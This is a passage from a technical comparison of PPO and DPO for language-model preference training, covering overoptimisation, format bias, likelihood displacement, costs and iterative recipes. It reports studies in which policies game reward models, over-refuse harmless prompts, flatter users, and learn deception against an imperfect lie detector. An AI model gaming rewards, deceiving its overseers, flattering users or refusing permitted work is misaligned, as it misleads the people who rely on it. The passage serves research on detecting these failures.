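E appears among sixteen samples from the starting model for only 0.16% of prompts, so a relabelled dataset would rarely contain it. PPO keeps sampling throughout the run, so it has far more chances to produce E. Training on a fixed dataset is therefore less likely to encounter the reward model's rare mistakes.

DPO can still learn the reward model's common errors. If the reward model overrates lists and a third of the sampled responses contain one, 44% of random pairs will compare a response with a list to one without, and the bias can affect the label of each of these pairs. DPO learns from the wrong labels as readily as from correct ones because its loss doesn't distinguish between them.

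DPO can overoptimise even when people supplied all the labels. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) trained models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters on human comparisons of Reddit summaries. They used DPO and two related losses, each with seven values of β, and had GPT-4 compare the models' summaries with the dataset's own. As the policies moved further from the reference model, win rates rose and then fell. In the runs with the loosest KL constraint, the win rate peaked after a quarter of one pass through the data. The formula from the PPO experiments fitted these results well, but a quadratic in d fitted them about as well.

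The two studies seem to disagree about how policy size affects overoptimisation. Under PPO, a 6-billion-parameter policy peaked at almost the same KL divergence as a 1.2-billion-parameter one. Under DPO, the 1-billion-parameter policy overoptimised almost at once, while the largest was much less affected. This is probably because a DPO policy serves as its own reward model through the implicit reward, so a small policy is also a weak reward model.

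Neither the training loss nor the implicit reward's accuracy on preference pairs predicted the win rate for a given model size. The policy can therefore get worse during a DPO run while both metrics look normal. IPO, which has a fixed target margin, was less prone to this problem. Hard labels from a reward model also put no limit on the margin, so a developer who relabels should expect the same pattern and save several checkpoints within the first pass through the data.

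One remedy for wrong labels is to limit the influence of any single pair. Ordinary DPO scales each pair's gradient by a factor σ(−m), which approaches 1 when the policy strongly contradicts the label. Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Provably Mitigating Corruption, Overoptimization, and Verbosity Simultaneously*, add a noise term to each pair, which caps this factor at a constant λ. The cap protects against scattered mistakes, such as those of an inattentive annotator. It is less likely to help with a reward model's consistent biases, because the policy soon learns to agree with them and the cap no longer applies.

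### Length, bold type and lists

*From Lists to Emojis* tested how a small bias in the preference data reaches the finished policy. The researchers removed bold type and lists from a set of UltraFeedback pairs, then added pairs in which only the chosen response used bold type or a list. The added pairs made up 0.70% of the data for bold type and 1.40% for lists. When two responses differed only in format, the resulting reward model scored the bold one higher 83% of the time, up from 57.5% without the added data, and the one with a list higher 80% of the time, up from 51%.

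Three training methods used this reward model, all starting from the same 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model. Offline DPO used 60,000 prompts at once and paired the best and worst of five responses from the starting policy. Iterative DPO split the prompts into three rounds and generated new responses in each. The table gives the percentage of responses containing each format, the length-corrected win rate on AlpacaEval, and accuracy on GSM8K.

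| Policy | Bold type | Lists | AlpacaEval | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 0.4 | 27.0 | 10.2 | 76.9 |
| Offline DPO | 4.2 | 44.8 | 21.4 | 79.4 |
| Iterative DPO | 26.9 | 55.6 | 33.1 | 80.5 |
| PPO | 22.7 | 46.9 | 28.8 | 73.6 |

Every method amplified the bias, but PPO and iterative DPO, which sampled new responses during training, amplified it most. Unfamiliar text doesn't explain the difference, because offline DPO also trained on the policy's own responses. The first round of iterative DPO, on 20,000 prompts, produced about as much bias as offline DPO on all 60,000. Responses from an already biased policy added much more bias than additional data from the starting policy. PPO did not amplify the bias more than iterative DPO, so the loss matters less here than the source of the responses.

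The AlpacaEval scores rise along with the bias, perhaps partly because the judge shares it. In the same paper's test of paired responses, GPT-4 Turbo chose the bold version 89.5% of the time and the version with a list 75.8% of the time. A gold judge with the same biases as the reward model can't expose this failure, but simple counts of bold type, lists and words in the policy's responses can.

Removing every pair with bold type or lists to correct the bias discarded 57% of the data and lowered the reward model's accuracy on hard chat comparisons from 71.4% to 64.4%. A better method was to train the reward model to output two scores, one for quality and one for format, and penalise any correlation between the quality score and a count of formatting elements. This reduced the preference for bold type from 89% to 50.5% and for lists from 92.5% to 53%, while accuracy stayed about the same or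 improved. But the developer has to know which pattern to count. A public reward model that other researchers had corrected for several biases preferred lists 84% of the time, compared with 68.5% for the model they had started from.

For length, the developer can subtract a penalty of ω per token from the score. Chen and colleagues derive the matching change to DPO. The optimal policy then depends on r − ω × length, so solving for r adds ω × length to the implicit reward, and the loss becomes

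loss = −log σ(m + ω(length of chosen − length of rejected)).

Suppose the length penalty ω is 0.01 per token, and the chosen response scores one point higher but is 100 tokens longer. With a soft label, the loss is lowest at a margin of zero, so the policy learns nothing from the pair. With a hard label, the margin still grows without limit, but training pushes it up less strongly. The penalty also treats a proof that needs the extra length the same as padding. In experiments by Rafailov and colleagues, correcting for length changed how win rate varied with KL divergence but did not stop overoptimisation, and may have made it worse.

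### When the chosen response becomes less likely

The DPO loss depends only on the margin, so it can fall while both responses lose probability. For example, suppose C is chosen and B is rejected, with reference probabilities of 0.2 and 0.3. If training lowers these probabilities to 0.10 and 0.02, the margin at β = 1 rises from 0 to 2.0 and the loss falls from 0.69 to 0.13. The 38% of the policy's probability that C and B lost has moved to A and D, which are not in the pair.

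DPO can make the preferred response less likely even as it widens that response's margin over the rejected one. Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, call this likelihood displacement and trace it to pairs whose responses are too similar. A toy example shows why. A language model scores each possible next word by multiplying its internal state by a vector for that word. Suppose each vector is a single number on a scale from disagreement to agreement, with −2 for "Never", −1 for "No" and +1 for "Yes". To favour "No" over "Never", training moves the internal state towards agreement. A move of 2 lowers the score of "Never" by 4 and of "No" by 2, and raises the score of "Yes" by 2. If the model started with 85% "No", 10% "Never" and 5% "Yes", it ends with 24%, 0.4% and 76%. It now usually answers "Yes", even though the margin of "No" over "Never" has grown as DPO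 requires.

Real models did something similar after training on a single prompt. When a 1-billion-parameter model was trained to prefer "No" over "Never", its probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to as little as 0.01, and "Yes" was among the words that became more likely. Displacement can also be harmless. When Llama-3-8B was trained to prefer "Yes" over "No", its probability of "Yes" fell from 0.99 to 0.03, but other spellings of "yes" replaced it.

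The same researchers then tried to train two chat models to refuse unsafe requests, using relabelled samples. Each model wrote two responses to every prompt. A judge model ranked refusals above compliance, and a reward model broke ties. DPO lowered the refusal rate on the training prompts from 80.5% to 54.8% for Gemma-2B-IT and from 74.4% to 33.4% for Llama-3-8B-Instruct, with similar falls on new prompts. For more than 70% of the prompts, both responses were refusals, so most pairs trained the model to prefer one refusal over another. This training moved probability from refusals to compliant responses. Breaking the ties at random gave similar results, which suggests that a more accurate reward model would not have prevented the failure.

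Their remedy is to drop pairs that look alike to the model. The similarity score adds up the model's hidden states over each response, takes the inner product of the two sums, and subtracts the squared length of the chosen response's sum. Computing it takes one pass through the data and no training. Counting the edits needed to turn one response into the other did not identify the harmful pairs. Training on the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-corrected similarity raised refusal rates instead of lowering them. Keeping up to 15% gave similar results, but refusals fell again when more pairs were kept. Few developers can discard 85% of a general dataset, so this remedy is most practical for a narrow safety set or for removing only the worst pairs.

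Another option is to add a supervised fine-tuning term to the loss, which directly rewards the policy for keeping the chosen responses likely. In the same experiment, this prevented the fall in refusals but raised them less than filtering did. Chen and colleagues derive a similar term to counter overoptimisation. They fit the reward pessimistically, so that responses rare in the data get lower rewards, and in the DPO version this becomes a bonus for the log-probability of typical responses. However, such a term also discourages good responses that the data lack.

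A falling log-probability for the chosen responses is a warning sign but doesn't prove failure. In the summarisation runs by Rafailov and colleagues, win rates at first improved as these probabilities fell, and got worse only later. The developer has to sample from the policy to find out which responses became more likely. Sampling new pairs for another round can also correct the problem, because a response that has wrongly become common will then appear in the data and get a low score. This may be why iterative DPO became so safe in the experiments by Xu and colleagues.

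Probability can also move to invalid output. In *Direct Preference Density Alignment for Conversational Audio Equalization*, Stylianou, Martinez Nuevo and colleagues (2026) trained models of 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters to turn requests such as "make it warmer" into two loudspeaker settings. They estimated a reward for every setting from about 90,000 user choices, and used it to build offline DPO pairs and to score responses during GRPO. The table shows how often the output had the required format.

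| β | GRPO, 0.5B | GRPO, 1.5B | DPO, 0.5B | DPO, 1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.1 | 100% | 100% | 47% | 0% |
| 0.5 | 100% | 100% | 81% | 69% |
| 1.0 | 94% | 100% | 98% | 10% |

GRPO gives every malformed response the lowest reward as soon as it appears, so the policy can learn the format directly. The first DPO row is hard to interpret because at β = 0 the DPO loss is the same for every policy and provides no training signal. The last column shows that a larger β does not reliably prevent malformed responses. These are small models on a narrow task, and the test prompts all concern the clarity of voices. An obvious precaution is to add a format checker to the labelling step and use malformed samples as rejected responses, but this covers only the kinds of malformed response that the starting model already produces.

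### Failures inside the PPO loop

Errors in PPO's value model can push the policy in the wrong direction even if the reward model is perfect. If the value model predicts −1 for the example prompt instead of 1, all four advantages are positive, so PPO reinforces whatever it samples. Four draws miss D, the best response, 66% of the time, and training on a batch of A, A, B and C then lowers D's probability.

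An explained variance near zero means the value model's predictions are no better than a constant, and a negative value means they are worse. A warm-up and more frequent value-model updates can help.

The objective itself causes some of the loss of variety. We can measure variety as the exponential of the policy's entropy, which gives the effective number of different responses. In the four-response example, this number is 3.6 for the reference model. For the optimal policy, it is 3.5 at β = 1, 2.0 at β = 0.5 and barely more than 1 at β = 0.1. A small β therefore leaves little variety, however well PPO works.

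Sampling can reduce variety further, even among equally good responses. Suppose D has two versions, both with a reward of 3, and the policy writes one 6% of the time and the other 4%. If each version has its own parameter, the average PPO update raises that parameter in proportion to the version's probability times its advantage, so the more common version gets a larger increase and extends its lead. The KL penalty pulls the two back towards their original ratio, but only weakly when β is small. DPO with hard labels has a similar problem, since any label on two equally good responses pushes one of them down.

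A developer can detect a loss of variety by sampling several responses to each of a fixed set of prompts, always at the same temperature, and comparing them over time. Average reward won't reveal the loss, because a policy that repeats one excellent answer scores very well. A higher β preserves more variety but lowers the score. Rewarding entropy directly lowers the score less, but it can also add random variation that no user wants.

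Large KL divergence is the third cost to watch. In the four-response example, each further gain in reward requires more movement away from the reference model:

| Policy | Average reward | KL divergence | Extra reward per extra unit of KL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 1.00 | 0 | – |
| Optimum at β = 1 | 2.08 | 0.54 | 2.0 |
| Optimum at β = 0.5 | 2.69 | 1.40 | 0.7 |
| Always D | 3.00 | 2.30 | 0.3 |

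The reward gains that require the most KL divergence are also the least trustworthy, because they come from responses unlike those the reward model was trained on. The usual graph of reward against training steps hides this. In the PPO runs by Gao and colleagues, KL divergence grew roughly with the square of the number of steps, while the learned reward eventually grew roughly with the square root of the KL divergence. The learned reward therefore climbed at a nearly constant rate per step, even as the gold score fell. Plotting the learned reward against KL divergence shows how far the policy moved for each gain. A higher β, a lower learning rate and an earlier stop all limit this movement, but only an independent judge can show when the policy has moved too far.

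### Refusals, agreement and honesty

Safety training can also make a model refuse harmless requests. PPO can cause this if the reward model scores every refusal highly, and DPO can cause it through the chosen responses in the relabelled dataset. The refusal rate on unsafe prompts would still look excellent, so the developer also has to measure refusals on harmless prompts that resemble unsafe ones, and include such prompts in training.

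Sycophancy means telling users what they want to hear, for instance by agreeing with a mistaken claim. If annotators prefer responses that agree with them, the reward model learns that preference. Relabelling with that model then puts agreeable answers among the chosen responses, while PPO lets the policy find new ways to agree. *From Lists to Emojis* measured a milder, related bias towards responses with an affirmative opening such as "Sure". GPT-4 Turbo preferred these responses 89% of the time, compared with 28.5% to 59.5% for the four scoring and pairwise reward models tested. These figures show only that the choice of labeller affects how much flattery the labels reward, since an affirmative opening is not a false statement.

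The developer can test for sycophancy by asking the policy the same factual question twice, once with the user suggesting the right answer and once with the user suggesting a wrong one, and counting how often the reply changes to match. Before relabelling, the developer can also check the reward model by comparing its scores for a correct reply and for a false one that agrees with the user. Adding pairs in which the chosen response corrects the user may help, provided that the reward model doesn't learn to favour contradiction.

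Gaps in what the supervisor can detect matter even more for outright deception. In *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*, Cundy and Gleave (2025) trained policies on labels informed by an imperfect lie detector. They found deception rates above 85% in some GRPO runs, but below 25% with DPO at realistic detector accuracy. GRPO also produced honest policies when the detector was better or the KL penalty was stronger. For either method, the final check of honesty should use evidence that did not contribute to the labels or rewards.

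### What to log during each run

PPO generates new responses at every step, which the developer can examine during the run. DPO on a fixed dataset does not, so the developer has to sample from the policy at checkpoints, using the same prompts and temperature each time.

| What to log | Warning sign in PPO | Warning sign in DPO on relabelled pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Gold judge's verdict on checkpoints | falls while the reward score rises | falls while the loss falls |
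| KL divergence on new samples | grows much faster than the score | keeps growing after the judge's verdict has peaked |
| Length, bold type and lists | rise without better verdicts from people | exceed their rate in the chosen responses |
| Log-probability of the chosen responses | not applicable | falls along with that of the rejected ones, and new samples get worse |
| Refusals on unsafe and harmless prompts | rise on harmless prompts | fall on unsafe prompts |
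| Valid format | malformed responses score well | malformed responses become more common |
| Variety among responses to one prompt | shrinks while the average score rises | shrinks as the margins grow |
| Value model's explained variance | stays near zero or turns negative | not applicable |
| Replies to a user's false claim | agreement becomes more common | agreement becomes more common |

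## Costs, and methods that combine the two

PPO and DPO on relabelled pairs need similar amounts of arithmetic, but PPO usually takes several times longer, mostly because it generates responses during training.

### An estimate of the arithmetic

Suppose the policy, reference model, reward model and value model each have N parameters, and all responses are equally long. As a rule of thumb, running a model over one token takes about 2N arithmetic operations, and a training step, which also computes gradients, takes about 6N. The table gives the total operations for one prompt, per token of response length, excluding the prompt's own tokens.

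| Work | PPO, one update pass | Old pair, relabelled | Pair from five new responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generate responses | 2N | – | 10N |
| Score them with the reward model | 2N | 4N | 10N |
| Compute reference probabilities | 2N | 4N | 4N |
| Predict values | 2N | – | – |
| Train the policy | 6N | 12N | 12N |
| Train the value model | 6N | – | – |
| Total | 20N | 20N | 36N |

Training takes 12N for both methods, because PPO trains two models on one response while DPO trains one model on two. Making four PPO passes over each batch repeats only the training, which raises PPO's total to 56N. Choosing a DPO pair from 16 new responses instead of five takes 80N.

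This rough estimate changes if the models differ in size. With a 70-billion-parameter reward model and 8-billion-parameter models for everything else, PPO needs about 284 billion operations per token of response length, while sampling and scoring five responses for DPO needs 908 billion, mostly for the reward model.

DPO therefore does not clearly require less computation than PPO. Its savings come mainly from keeping fewer models in memory, generating no text during training, and building a dataset that can be reused for many runs.

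### Memory

In a common set-up with 16-bit weights and the Adam optimiser, a model in training takes up about 16 bytes per parameter for its weights, gradients and the optimiser's running averages, while a frozen model takes up 2. With four 8-billion-parameter models, PPO needs about 288 gigabytes, not counting the intermediate results of each pass. DPO needs 144 gigabytes for the policy and the reference model.

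Storing the reference probabilities before training removes the reference model from memory too, which cuts the total to 128 gigabytes. *Tulu 3* (2024), the Allen Institute for AI's report on a family of open models, describes this saving. The team also ran the chosen and rejected responses through the policy separately instead of together. Both changes reduced peak memory and left the training loss almost the same.

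### Measured times

In 2024 Ivison and colleagues trained a 13-billion-parameter policy on UltraFeedback with each method. Training the reward model took about ten hours, and PPO then took three days. DPO took nine hours on the original labels. Based on the arithmetic alone, DPO should have taken longer, because it made three passes over the pairs, at a total of 40N to 48N, while PPO made one pass at about 20N.

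Generation is a tenth of PPO's arithmetic in the estimate, but it took more than 95% of the training time. A model writes one token at a time and reads all its weights from memory for each one, so the processors are idle much of the time. The training step is more efficient because it processes all the tokens of a finished response together.

Generating many responses at once is faster because they share each memory read. When Ivison and colleagues raised the batch from 64 prompts to 512, the time for a PPO run fell from 60 hours to 12. The average score fell from 61.7 to 61.1, probably because the policy had changed by the time it trained on the later responses in each batch. A run using 256 prompts with four responses each took 32 hours and scored 61.4. Larger batches also made training unstable until the team recomputed the value model's predictions for every minibatch.

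*Tulu 3* reports a similar difference. PPO took about 28 hours on two multi-GPU machines and DPO took about four hours on one, so PPO used about 14 times as many machine-hours. The PPO policy scored slightly lower on average, though the team had tuned neither PPO nor its reward model. DPO trained directly on preference labels from a language-model judge, and only PPO used the reward model.

Neither of the DPO times includes generating and scoring new responses. A developer who relabels fresh samples has to add the time for that work, but can do it in large batches before training, on whatever hardware generates text most cheaply.

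Other published timings are harder to interpret. *Aligning Language Models with Offline Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) reports 730 GPU-hours for PPO and 65 for its own offline methods, with 100,000 samples each. Its PPO system was not fully optimised, and data dependencies left some of the hardware idle. *Towards Cost-Effective Reward Guided Text Generation* (2025) reports shorter times for PPO than for DPO, with 106 minutes against 150 in one pair of runs. But PPO ran on an A100 GPU and DPO on a slower A40, and DPO used LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights instead of the whole model. Elapsed times are weak evidence about the algorithms unless the hardware and training methods match.

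### Reuse and engineering

Tuning usually takes several runs, and DPO can use the same data for all of them. With five new responses per prompt, generation, scoring and reference probabilities take 24N of compute once, and each training pass adds 12N, so ten one-pass runs take 144N. Ten one-pass PPO runs take 200N, and each has to generate its own responses.

A stored dataset lets the developer inspect the pairs, remove bad ones and train again. If a better reward model becomes available, the developer can use it to rescore the old responses without generating new ones. But the responses become less useful as the policy grows less similar to the model that generated them, and a policy built on a different base model may need its own responses.

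Once responses have been scored, making more pairs from them takes little extra work, but the extra pairs don't always help. In *Tulu 3*, expanding UltraFeedback from 64,000 to 383,000 pairs by pairing more responses to the same prompts left average performance after DPO about the same. Adding new prompts did improve it, so money for more data is better spent on new prompts than on every possible pair.

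DPO is also easier to add to existing software. In December 2023, Interconnects' *Do we need RL for RLHF?* attributed much of DPO's popularity to this simplicity, and argued that data and tools limited open models more than the choice of optimiser did. The post also suggested that a new kind of preference data might require a new version of DPO, whereas reinforcement learning can use any numerical score. Relabelling largely avoids this problem, because a reward model trained on any kind of feedback can choose the better response in a pair.

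PPO needs software that coordinates generation and training. *Tulu 3* ran generation on separate GPUs at the same time as training, so neither group of GPUs had to wait for the other to finish a batch. As a result, the policy always trained on the second-latest batch of responses. This arrangement made it possible to train a 405-billion-parameter model, but it takes more engineering than running DPO on a fixed file of preference pairs.

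### Iterative DPO, step by step

Iterative DPO keeps the DPO loss but replaces the dataset as the policy changes. Each round has four steps.

1. The current policy writes several responses to each prompt.
2. The frozen reward model scores them, and the code marks a chosen and a rejected response.
3. DPO trains the policy on the new pairs.
4. The updated policy writes the responses for the next round.

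The benefit is largest for good responses that the starting model rarely writes. With 16 samples per prompt, a response with a probability of 0.001 appears for 1.6% of prompts. If a round of training raises its probability to 0.01, perhaps by reinforcing similar responses, it appears for 15% of prompts in the next round.

In *RLHF Workflow*, Dong, Xiong and colleagues (2024) published a complete recipe of this kind. They first fine-tuned Llama 3 8B on public instruction data and trained a reward model on a mixture of public preference datasets. They then divided 60,000 prompts into three rounds of 20,000.

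For each prompt, the policy generated half of its responses at a temperature of 1.0 and half at 0.7. The highest- and lowest-scoring responses formed a pair, and the code dropped pairs of identical responses. The paper gives both 8 and 16 as the number of responses per prompt. With one training pass, the compute per pair is 48N for 8 responses and 80N for 16. DPO used a learning rate of 0.0000005, batches of 128 pairs, a β of 0.1 and two passes over the data.

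The original supervised fine-tuned model stayed the reference model in every round, so the KL penalty always measured distance from that model. Each round continued training from the latest policy. Restarting from the supervised fine-tuned model on all the pairs so far would have meant training on 20,000, then 40,000, then 60,000 pairs. Continuing with only the new pairs would halve that total, which matches the saving Dong and colleagues report.

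| Policy | AlpacaEval | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning only | 10.2 | 5.6 |
| Offline DPO | 22.5 | 22.4 |
| Iterative DPO | 31.3 | 29.1 |
| Iterative DPO, with a length penalty | 38.1 | 22.1 |
| Iterative DPO, UltraRM-13B as reward model | 20.7 | 24.3 |

Iterative DPO beat offline DPO by 8.8 points on AlpacaEval and 6.7 on Arena-Hard. The comparison does not isolate the effect of relabelling, because the responses also differed. The gain on AlpacaEval disappeared with a different public reward model, UltraRM-13B. UltraRM-13B's scores correlated more strongly with length, and the policy trained with it wrote longer responses. Repeated rounds can't make up for an unsuitable reward model, because each round uses it to choose the pairs.

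The length penalty subtracted 0.001 points per character and reduced the average response length on Arena-Hard from 656 to 382. The length-corrected AlpacaEval score rose, but the Arena-Hard score fell to about the level of offline DPO. Scores also depend on how the automatic judge is set up. With another configuration of the AlpacaEval judge, the main policy scored 37.2 instead of 31.3.

### How often to refresh the data

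Dong and colleagues generated new responses about every 312 updates, the number needed for two passes over 20,000 pairs. Online DPO brings generation back into the training loop, with new responses for every update. At two responses per prompt, it takes about 24N of compute, slightly more than one-pass PPO. It still needs no value model, so it uses three 8-billion-parameter models taking up 160 gigabytes, while PPO uses four taking up 288.

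Later work suggests refreshing the generator periodically as a middle course. In 2025, Lanchantin and colleagues found that refreshing it every 5 or 10 updates was enough for chat prompts, and every 100 for mathematics. With their settings, training on chat prompts was too unstable at an interval of 100. They had only 1,000 chat prompts, which the policy went through in 32 updates, so it would have gone through the set about three times before the generator changed. The right interval therefore depends on the number of prompts as well as on how fast the policy changes.

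Waiting between refreshes makes generation more efficient because the generator keeps the same weights for the whole interval and can write responses to all the prompts in parallel while the policy trains. Lanchantin and colleagues used 32 GPUs for training and 8 for generation in their single-task runs. A longer interval also leaves time to recheck the reward model on each new batch. For a model that takes a lot of compute to run, another option is to keep the old responses and apply the two changes from *Humanline*.

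### DPO before reinforcement learning

Some developers use DPO as a relatively cheap first stage and follow it with reinforcement learning. In a passage quoted by Interconnects, the team behind Starling, a 7-billion-parameter chat model released in 2023, suggested building a strong starting model with offline methods such as DPO. The team suggested then improving the model's helpfulness and harmlessness with a reward model and online reinforcement learning.

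#### Tülu 3

The *Tulu 3* recipe has three stages: supervised fine-tuning, DPO, and reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers. The DPO stage used preference pairs labelled by a general language model rather than a trained reward model. For each prompt, four models drawn from a pool wrote responses, and GPT-4o rated each one from 1 to 5 for helpfulness, instruction-following, honesty and truthfulness. The response with the highest average became the chosen one, and a random lower-rated response became the rejected one.

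Including pairs in which one response came from the supervised fine-tuned model itself improved results over using only other models' responses. The choice of judge mattered less. DPO policies trained on the same 10,000 UltraFeedback prompts and responses, with labels from five judges, averaged between 56.6 and 57.3. When the team regenerated both the responses and the labels for three existing datasets, DPO did better than on the originals, but this doesn't show how much of the improvement came from the new labels.

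The team used a version of DPO that divides each log-ratio by the length of the response. They set β to 5, which for a 100-token response has the same effect as a β of 0.05 in ordinary DPO. The final datasets had about 271,000 pairs for the 8-billion-parameter model and 334,000 for the 70-billion-parameter model.

PPO then trained the model on roughly 30,000 prompts in mathematics and precise instruction-following. A correct response earned 10 points and an incorrect one earned none. A learned reward model provided the starting weights for the value model but did not contribute to the rewards. Adding its scores had made results noisier in a test on GSM8K. IFEval, in the table below, tests whether responses follow exact instructions, such as a minimum length.

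| | 8B after DPO | 8B after PPO | 70B after DPO | 70B after PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPU-hours for the stage | 80 | 520 | 1,216 | 2,880 |
| Average score | 64.4 | 64.8 | 75.9 | 76.0 |
| GSM8K | 84.3 | 87.6 | 93.5 | 93.5 |
| MATH | 42.0 | 43.7 | 62.3 | 63.0 |
| IFEval | 81.1 | 82.4 | 82.6 | 83.2 |
| Safety | 87.2 | 85.5 | 89.0 | 88.3 |

At the smaller model size, PPO took several times as long to train as DPO and produced a small average gain, mostly in the skills it rewarded. The final PPO models needed less time than this, because the team kept checkpoints from before the end of each run. Safety fell slightly at both model sizes.

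The team also tested whether the DPO stage helped the PPO stage. On GSM8K, PPO reached the same training reward from a supervised fine-tuned model as from a DPO-trained one, but it had to move the supervised model further from its starting point. The stronger starting model usually did better on the test set.

#### Olmo 3

A year later, in *Olmo 3*, Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) used the same order of stages to train two more Allen Institute for AI model sizes, 7 and 32 billion parameters. The version that writes out its reasoning improved at each stage. Reinforcement learning brought larger gains after DPO than directly after supervised fine-tuning, which supports using DPO to prepare a model for reinforcement learning.

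The DPO pairs followed a method called delta learning, which relies on a clear contrast in quality between the two responses. The result therefore supports using DPO before reinforcement learning, but doesn't test labels from a reward model. For the version that answers without written reasoning, the team also adjusted response lengths to encourage short answers, and its answers stayed short through the reinforcement learning that followed. The reinforcement learning built on GRPO and covered general chat as well as tasks with checkable answers.

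Post-training took about 9 of the 56 days needed to produce the 32-billion-parameter reasoning model on a cluster of 1,024 GPUs. At the $2 per GPU-hour that Ettinger and colleagues assumed, nine days of the whole cluster cost about $440,000. They ran each stage several times with different settings, so being able to reuse a dataset matters even to a large developer.

#### Llama and Nemotron

Dong and colleagues list Meta's 2024 Llama 3 instruction models as trained with rejection sampling (fine-tuning on the highest-scoring of several responses), DPO and PPO. Their list does not include the order of the steps or the source of the labels, so it shows only that a large developer combined the methods.

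NVIDIA has used a reward model in both of the ways compared here, in the reward-aware preference loss for Nemotron-4 340B and in reinforcement learning for Nemotron-Cascade.

#### Which stage should come first

The Allen Institute recipes put preference training before most of the training on checkable answers. An experiment by Lanchantin and colleagues gives some support for that order, though it used online DPO throughout. The labels came from the same reward model and answer checker as in their other runs. GPT-4o judged the responses on the two chat benchmarks.

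| Training | Math500 | AlpacaEval | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat only | 35.0 | 62.8 | 50.4 |
| Mathematics only | 58.7 | 36.2 | 34.9 |
| Chat, then mathematics | 54.7 | 71.9 | 62.3 |
| Mathematics, then chat | 33.3 | 78.8 | 61.2 |
| Both together | 57.3 | 65.6 | 57.1 |

Ending with chat training erased the gains in mathematics, while ending with mathematics training restored most of them and didn't harm chat. The second stages used up to 100,000 prompts, compared with 1,000 for chat alone, so longer training may partly explain the higher chat scores.

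Most of these recipes don't show whether PPO with a learned reward model adds anything after DPO with the same reward model's labels. The two-stage experiment by Gou and Nguyen comes closer to testing this because it used one reward model for both stages, but it also changed the reference model, so the gain is hard to attribute.
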